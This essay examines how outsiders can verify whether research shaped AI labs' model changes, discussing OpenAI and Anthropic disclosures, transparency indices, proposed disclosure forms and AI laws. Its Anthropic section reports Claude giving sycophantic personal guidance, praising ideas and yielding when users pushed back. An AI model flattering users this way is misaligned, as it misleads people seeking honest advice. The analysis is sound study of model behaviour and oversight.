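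In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer said it hoped OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year. About six months later, OpenAI published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which has different figures and no update to the weekly shares. The company reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, again on internal tests and without the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut unsafe ones by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. Because OpenAI switched from reporting the fall in bad responses to reporting the rise in good ones, nobody can tell whether this improvement was larger or smaller than October's.

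### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic was more explicit about how its research influenced a model. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier checked whether Claude was sycophantic, for example by giving way when challenged or praising ideas more than they deserved.

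Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% on spirituality and 25% on relationships, but relationships were a much more common subject, at 12% of the sample. They accounted for roughly 1,100 of the sycophantic conversations, about a third. Anthropic chose to work on relationships for that reason.

The researchers then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other areas. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. They criticized its first assessment or gave many one-sided details about a partner. Anthropic used these patterns to write synthetic scenarios for training new models. The model being trained produced two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution.

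To test the result, Anthropic gave the new models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and asked them to continue as if the earlier replies were their own. When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

#### From research to training

Anthropic's claim that the research shaped the training is a self-report, but the company could directly observe whether it was true. Anthropic described which finding it used, what it built from that finding and how it graded the results. The claim belongs in the top row of the earlier table of citations because it connects a named study to a specific change.

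The but-for test gives less support to the larger claim that the study made Anthropic care about sycophancy. The company already used sycophancy as a metric and had built a test for it in 2022, so it would probably have trained Opus 4.7 against it anyway. The study seems to have influenced the form of the change by determining its target, relationship advice under pressure from the user.

The conversations came from March and April 2026, yet by April 30 Anthropic had already trained and tested two models on scenarios derived from this work. Either it went from data to finished models within weeks, or an earlier analysis guided the training and the published percentages came later. Anthropic's post gives no date for the training. The second explanation would not make the account false, but the published 25% would not be the number that prompted the work.

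#### From training to behavior

Anthropic acknowledged that many things change between generations of a model, and that without a counterfactual it could make no causal claim about how much the new training data had reduced sycophancy. It did not report results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic scenarios, so readers can't separate the effect of those scenarios from the effects of other changes since Opus 4.6.

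Sycophancy fell in every area of guidance, not only relationships. Anthropic called this generalization, and it may be right, since a model that learns to stand firm when discussing a quarrel may also do so when discussing a business plan. But sycophancy would also have fallen everywhere if Opus 4.7 were a better model for unrelated reasons, so the result does little to show which explanation is correct. A fall in relationship guidance alone would have been better evidence that the new data worked.

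There are two more reasons to be cautious about the size of the fall. First, the 9% and 25% describe ordinary conversations, while the halving comes from a deliberately harsh test on conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, so it does not follow that sycophancy in relationship advice fell from 25% to 12.5%. Second, Claude graded the responses in both training and testing. A model trained to get good grades from one copy of Claude may also get them from another because both copies have the same blind spots. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, where users had given permission.

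### How reliable voluntary disclosure is

Both reports were voluntary, and companies do not publish this sort of information consistently. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and research into societal risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

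A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation from the company. The company may still have kept its promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. So the study measures how far outsiders can verify compliance, which is narrower than compliance but more relevant here. The public record also seldom shows whether a company would have acted differently without the commitments (the but-for test), so Wang and colleagues recommended that companies explain this themselves.

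*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Many developers published risk evaluations with too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This missing information affects both cases above, because OpenAI used the same definitions to train and grade its model, and Anthropic trained on imitations of the kind of conversation it later tested.

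The fall from 58 to 41 needs the same caution as OpenAI's scores, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian business magazine article, also warns about this. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked dropped from 74% to 30%. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report themselves.

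Some of the 100 indicators would help an investigator, such as whether a company discloses the effect of its safety measures, keeps a change log and protects whistleblowers. But none covers why a company changed a model's behavior, so a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing any influence research had.

Disclosure is worse on the subjects that sociotechnical researchers study. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and found that coverage of matters such as bias, privacy and labor conditions was sparse and often superficial. Reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. If that is generally true, public accounts of research influencing a lab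 will come disproportionately from cases where publishing suited the company.

These three studies are not fully independent, since Kevin Klyman is an author of all of them and Wang and colleagues modeled their method on the transparency index. A separate review is consistent with their findings. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave no company a grade above C+. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). If companies can quietly revise their commitments, those commitments are a poor record of what the companies originally intended.

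### The labs' side

Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy. To check OpenAI's claims, outsiders would need to read conversations in which people discuss suicide or describe delusions, and few of those users would want researchers to do that. Anthropic relied on automated graders for the same reason. Publishing the test conversations would also allow other companies, or the lab itself, to train new models on them, and the scores would then mean very little.

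Some commercial secrecy is also legitimate. Competitors could benefit from knowing the exact mix of rewards in a model's training, as could thieves from details of how a company guards its models. Wang and colleagues accept both concerns and add that companies may lack the authority to disclose information they have exchanged with governments or one another. But they argue that most companies could publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

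Publishing data can also bring a lab bad press. Platformer multiplied OpenAI's published percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and reported that 1.2 million people a week may be forming an unhealthy bond with it. The arithmetic is fair, and the article praised OpenAI for publishing the data, but a rival that had published nothing would have avoided such a headline. When critics treat every disclosure as an admission of fault, labs have a reason to stop publishing this kind of data.

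The limits that labs publish, like the admissions in the GPT-4o postmortem, are easier to believe than the successes they report. Anthropic's statement that it could make no causal claim is much more useful to an investigator than its percentages, because it shows what the company does not know.

Privacy and trade secrets explain why a lab would withhold conversations and reward formulas, but not why OpenAI reported an 80% fall without giving the starting rate. That rate would identify no user and would give a competitor almost nothing to copy.

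## What disclosure would settle the question

A starting rate would show how much a model improved, but not why the lab changed it. To establish why, outsiders need evidence for every step between the finding and the model's behavior. A lab could supply most of that evidence with six disclosures, although it could game each of them.

### Six disclosures and how a lab could game them

| Disclosure | What it helps to prove | How a lab could game it |
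|---|---|---|
| A dated decision record naming the evidence considered | Someone at the lab knew of the finding, and it entered the decision | Write the record afterwards, or list every paper anyone had read |
| A changelog giving the reasons for each behavior change | The lab carried out the decision | Leave out awkward changes, or give them all the same vague reason |
| Results with and without the change, other things equal | This change altered the behavior, rather than something else in the update | Train several pairs of models and publish the most flattering pair |
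| Snapshots kept for outside testing | The old and new versions behave differently | Keep a snapshot that differs from what people used in the app |
| Metrics and baselines fixed in advance | The improvement is as large as the lab claims | Register dozens of metrics and report the ones that improved |
| A report by an outside reviewer who has read the internal records | The lab's account of its decision matches what staff wrote at the time | Choose the reviewer, the files and what the report may include |

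The decision record matters most because it covers the links between research and behavior that outsiders can't see. It should also state what the team planned to do before it saw the evidence, since a list of evidence alone doesn't show whether the team would have acted differently without the research.

To prove that it didn't backdate a record, a lab can publish a fingerprint of the record on the day it makes the decision. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the record's contents, and changing a single word produces a different code. The lab can keep the record private for a year, then release it for readers to check against the fingerprint. A dishonest lab could publish fingerprints of three records that give different reasons and later release the most convenient one. Numbering every record in one public log would expose this, because readers would see that the lab had released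 record 43 and withheld 41 and 42.

Outsiders can check a changelog for gaps by testing the model. If auditors find that ten behaviors changed in an update and the log lists only six, the log is incomplete.

Comparing models with and without the change takes the most work. The lab starts from one earlier model, trains one version with the new data and one without it, and gives both the same tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no such comparison for Claude Opus 4.7. Because training is partly random, two versions trained on identical data will differ a little, so a careful lab would train several of each and publish all the results. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the lab got the idea from the research or from users' complaints.

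Snapshots let outsiders run their own tests. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable model versioning among the reasons machine-learning results are hard to reproduce. A useful archive would also include the app's hidden instructions.

Fixing metrics in advance works only if there are few of them. Suppose a lab registers 20 independent metrics, and the update affects none of them. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The lab should name one main metric and publish the results for all the others.

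An outside reviewer can confirm the middle links of the chain, but only if the lab doesn't control the review. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication. The reviewer should also choose which decisions to examine. If a lab made 40 changes and gave false reasons for eight, a reviewer who examines ten at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one of the eight, but may see none of them if the lab selects the ten.

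### A one-page form

The form below covers the invented case of the chatbot that pleads with departing users. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The chatbot stops pleading with users who say goodbye. Released June 9. |
| Plan before this evidence | None. On February 12 the team rejected the same change because it expected conversations to become 4% shorter. |
| Evidence considered | University study, published March 10, read March 17. User complaints, about 35 a week since January. |
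| Effect of each item | Study: the team reopened the question and added Spanish, where the study found the most pleading. Complaints: no effect beyond what the team knew in February. |
| Other pressures before the decision | Press coverage of the study. No lawsuit or regulator's inquiry. |
| Decision | April 14, by the head of product. The growth team objected. Record 43, fingerprint posted the same day. |
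| Action | 6,000 new training examples of short, friendly goodbyes. |
| Main metric, fixed April 20 | Share of 1,200 test goodbyes that lead to pleading. Target: 10% or less. |
| Results | March version: 20%. June version without the new examples: 18%. June version with them: 12%. Target missed. |
| Side effects | Average conversation 3% shorter. |
| Limits | One training run per version. An automated grader scored the answers, and staff checked 200 by hand. |
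| Snapshots | All three versions open to outside testers for two years. |
| Withheld | Exact reward settings (trade secret). Unredacted copy kept for five years. |
| Outside reviewer | Read records 38 to 43 and 60 staff messages, and interviewed four people. Confirms the dates and the February refusal. |

The February refusal is the most informative entry. The team said no in February and yes in April, but complaints arrived at the same rate in both months, so the complaints don't explain why it changed its mind. The press coverage was about the study and would not have existed without it.

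Records like these might turn up in 40% of cases where a study influenced the lab and 2% of cases where it did not. The likelihood ratio would be 20, which would raise the estimated probability of influence from 20% to 83%. If no outsider had read the records, a skeptic might raise the 2% to 10%, because a lab that wanted credit could invent the same story. The ratio would then be 4, and the estimate would rise only to 50%.

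The new examples account for only six points, give or take about three, of the eight-point drop in pleading between March and June, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect. The other two points are within the test's margin of error. Because the lab did only one training run per version, even the six-point effect might differ if it trained the models again.

A lab would also fill in the form when research made no difference. It might write "None" beside the study and explain that it had already scheduled the fix in January.

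### Objections

#### Trade secrets

A company might reasonably refuse to publish the exact mix of rewards in its training, but the form doesn't require it. For other sensitive information, the best answer is confidential review with a public summary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses this arrangement for audits of how large developers comply with its safety rules. From 2028, an independent auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

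The developer chooses what to redact, so it could hide embarrassing facts as well as secrets. Requiring it to describe and justify each redaction, as Illinois does, makes this harder. A lab could also delay publishing commercial details, such as the 3% fall in conversation length, until they are less useful to competitors.

#### User privacy

The form contains counts and rates, and the test goodbyes can be synthetic, so readers learn nothing about any particular user. Very small counts could still identify people, so the lab should suppress those counts.

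To check the lab's figures on real users, the reviewer could read only conversations that users had agreed to share. Those users may not be typical, so the check would test the grader but not show how often the chatbot pleads with other users.

#### Legal exposure

The most serious objection is that disclosure could expose the lab to legal liability. The lab in the example has admitted that it knew about the pleading in February and left it alone to avoid shortening conversations. A lawyer for someone harmed in March would want that entry as evidence. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, but that rule wouldn't cover the lab's decision in February, only the June fix. Strauss and colleagues accept that disclosing logs and training data may expose companies to liability, and think outside access will probably require legal safe harbors.

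A narrow safe harbor could stop plaintiffs from using the form itself as proof of fault but still let them demand the underlying records in discovery, so they would lose no evidence they could have obtained without the form. A broader shield would be harder to justify. An earlier version of California's SB 813, a bill on outside verification of AI systems, would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the version that became law only makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

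Even with a safe harbor, a nervous lab may route its discussions through lawyers to keep them privileged. The reviewer should at least report how many documents the lab withheld for that reason.

#### Cost

Most of the form takes little work to fill in, because the team already knows what it decided and why. Training a second version for comparison is expensive, but a lab could limit that step to changes it publicly credits to research and repeat only the last stage of training.

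There is no good estimate of what this would cost a lab. The nearest figure is a state agency's estimate, reported in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), that enrolling and overseeing AI auditors under a draft of that bill would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. Even if the form cost a lab $10 million a year, that would be 2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which California, New York and Illinois begin to treat a company as a large developer. Smaller companies could fill in a shorter form.

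#### Records written for show

Staff who know that outsiders will read a record may tailor it to them, and nobody can prevent a team from making the real decision in an unrecorded conversation. But the reviewer can measure how often the lab credits studies that didn't influence its decisions. Suppose the reviewer examines 20 changes that the lab had already decided on for other reasons and finds that its announcements credited a study for two of them, or 10%. If half of the labs that acted on a study would cite it, an explicit citation has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the announcements credited a study for ten of the 20, the ratio would be 1, and the lab's citations would be no evidence that research influenced it.

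A set of forms in which research always wins is also suspicious. Real organizations reject some studies and miss some targets.

### What laws and pledges require now

None of the recent AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a lab to tell the public why it changed a model's behavior. They do require a large developer that materially modifies its "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is worded almost identically in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly adopted it too, in SB 315. Enforcement of the New York law begins in January 2027, according to Morrison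 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Most sociotechnical research falls outside these laws because of how they define catastrophic risk. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A chatbot that makes thousands of lonely people more dependent on it doesn't qualify, however serious the total harm.

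The three laws also require developers to publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report must include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The report doesn't have to explain why the model behaves differently from the last one. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model is substantially modified, so an unannounced update may not require a report.

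All three laws prohibit material false statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its framework. A false claim that a study on loneliness prompted an update would not break these provisions, though it might break other laws.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond California and New York. The auditor must explain any material deviation from the act's requirements "and its rationale", so an outsider will have to find out why the company deviated. But the audit covers compliance with the safety rules, not the reasons for product decisions. Extending it to a sample of behavior changes would be a fairly small amendment, since the access and confidentiality rules already exist.

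California's governor signed two more laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. AB 1405 sets rules to keep AI auditors independent and creates a public registry of them by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the company they audited a signed report. These laws may produce people qualified to review a lab's decision records, but don't give them the right to see those records.

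The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring labs to give reasons. Under Annex XI, most providers of general-purpose models must document the key design choices in training and the rationale for them. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public would not see it. Training a chatbot not to plead could count as a key design choice. But the lab could meet the requirement by writing that the new training reduces emotional reliance, without naming the study or lawsuit that prompted it.

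The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires a little more for the most capable models. Signatories must record how and why they update their safety frameworks and the model reports they send to the AI Office. Because harmful manipulation is among the risks the code covers, a lab that retrained a manipulative model might have to explain the change, though only to the regulator.

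The Digital Services Act, another European law, gives vetted researchers their own right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. It applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service, and the company can object to requests that would expose trade secrets. Conversation data could supply the missing starting rate by showing how often a chatbot pleaded with real users, but it would not show what managers discussed before they changed the chatbot.

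In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. These evaluators could do most of what the reviewer on the form does. The pledges will help answer this question only if the evaluators may read records about ordinary product behavior, as well as dangerous capabilities, and publish their findings without the company's approval.

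### What researchers can do without the lab

Researchers can create some of this evidence themselves before they publish. A private notice, like the one the *Gender Shades* researchers sent, records when the lab learned of the finding. The notice is more useful if the researchers also ask whether the lab already knew about the problem and what it plans to do. A reply such as "we have a fix scheduled for August" is a dated statement of what the lab would have done without the study.

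The weeks between notice and publication are also the best time to compare the notified lab with its competitors. Once the study is public, other companies can read it and change their own products, which makes the study's effect on the notified lab look smaller than it was. Researchers should therefore test the lab and several competitors on the day of the notice and again just before publishing.

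Before the lab responds, researchers can also predict what it will change if it acts on their findings. In the invented case, they might predict that pleading will fall by at least twice as many points in Spanish as in English, and add that an equal fall would count as evidence against their influence. If they publish the prediction, the lab could follow it to look responsive. They can avoid this by publishing only the prediction's fingerprint and revealing the text later. Recording predictions in advance is not a complete remedy. Schwartz and colleagues note that this and similar reforms have led to "varying levels of improvement" in the social and behavioral sciences.

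The chatbot's answers take up little storage, about two megabytes for 1,200 answers of 300 words each. Researchers should deposit them with a repository that records the date, so that nobody can later accuse them of choosing or editing the answers to suit their conclusion.

A team that has found many small problems can run an experiment on the lab. Suppose it has found 20 minor failures in one chatbot. It reports ten of them, chosen at random, and holds back the other ten for three months. If the lab fixes seven of the reported failures and two of the unreported ones, reporting a failure raised its chance of being fixed by about 50 percentage points. If reporting made no difference, at least seven of the nine fixes would fall in the reported group only about 3.5% of the time.

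This experiment estimates what the lab would have done anyway, which is the hardest thing to learn about a single study. It has limits because fixing one failure may also fix another, and a lab that responds to private reports may still ignore published papers. Researchers should use it only for failures that are unlikely to hurt anyone during the three months.
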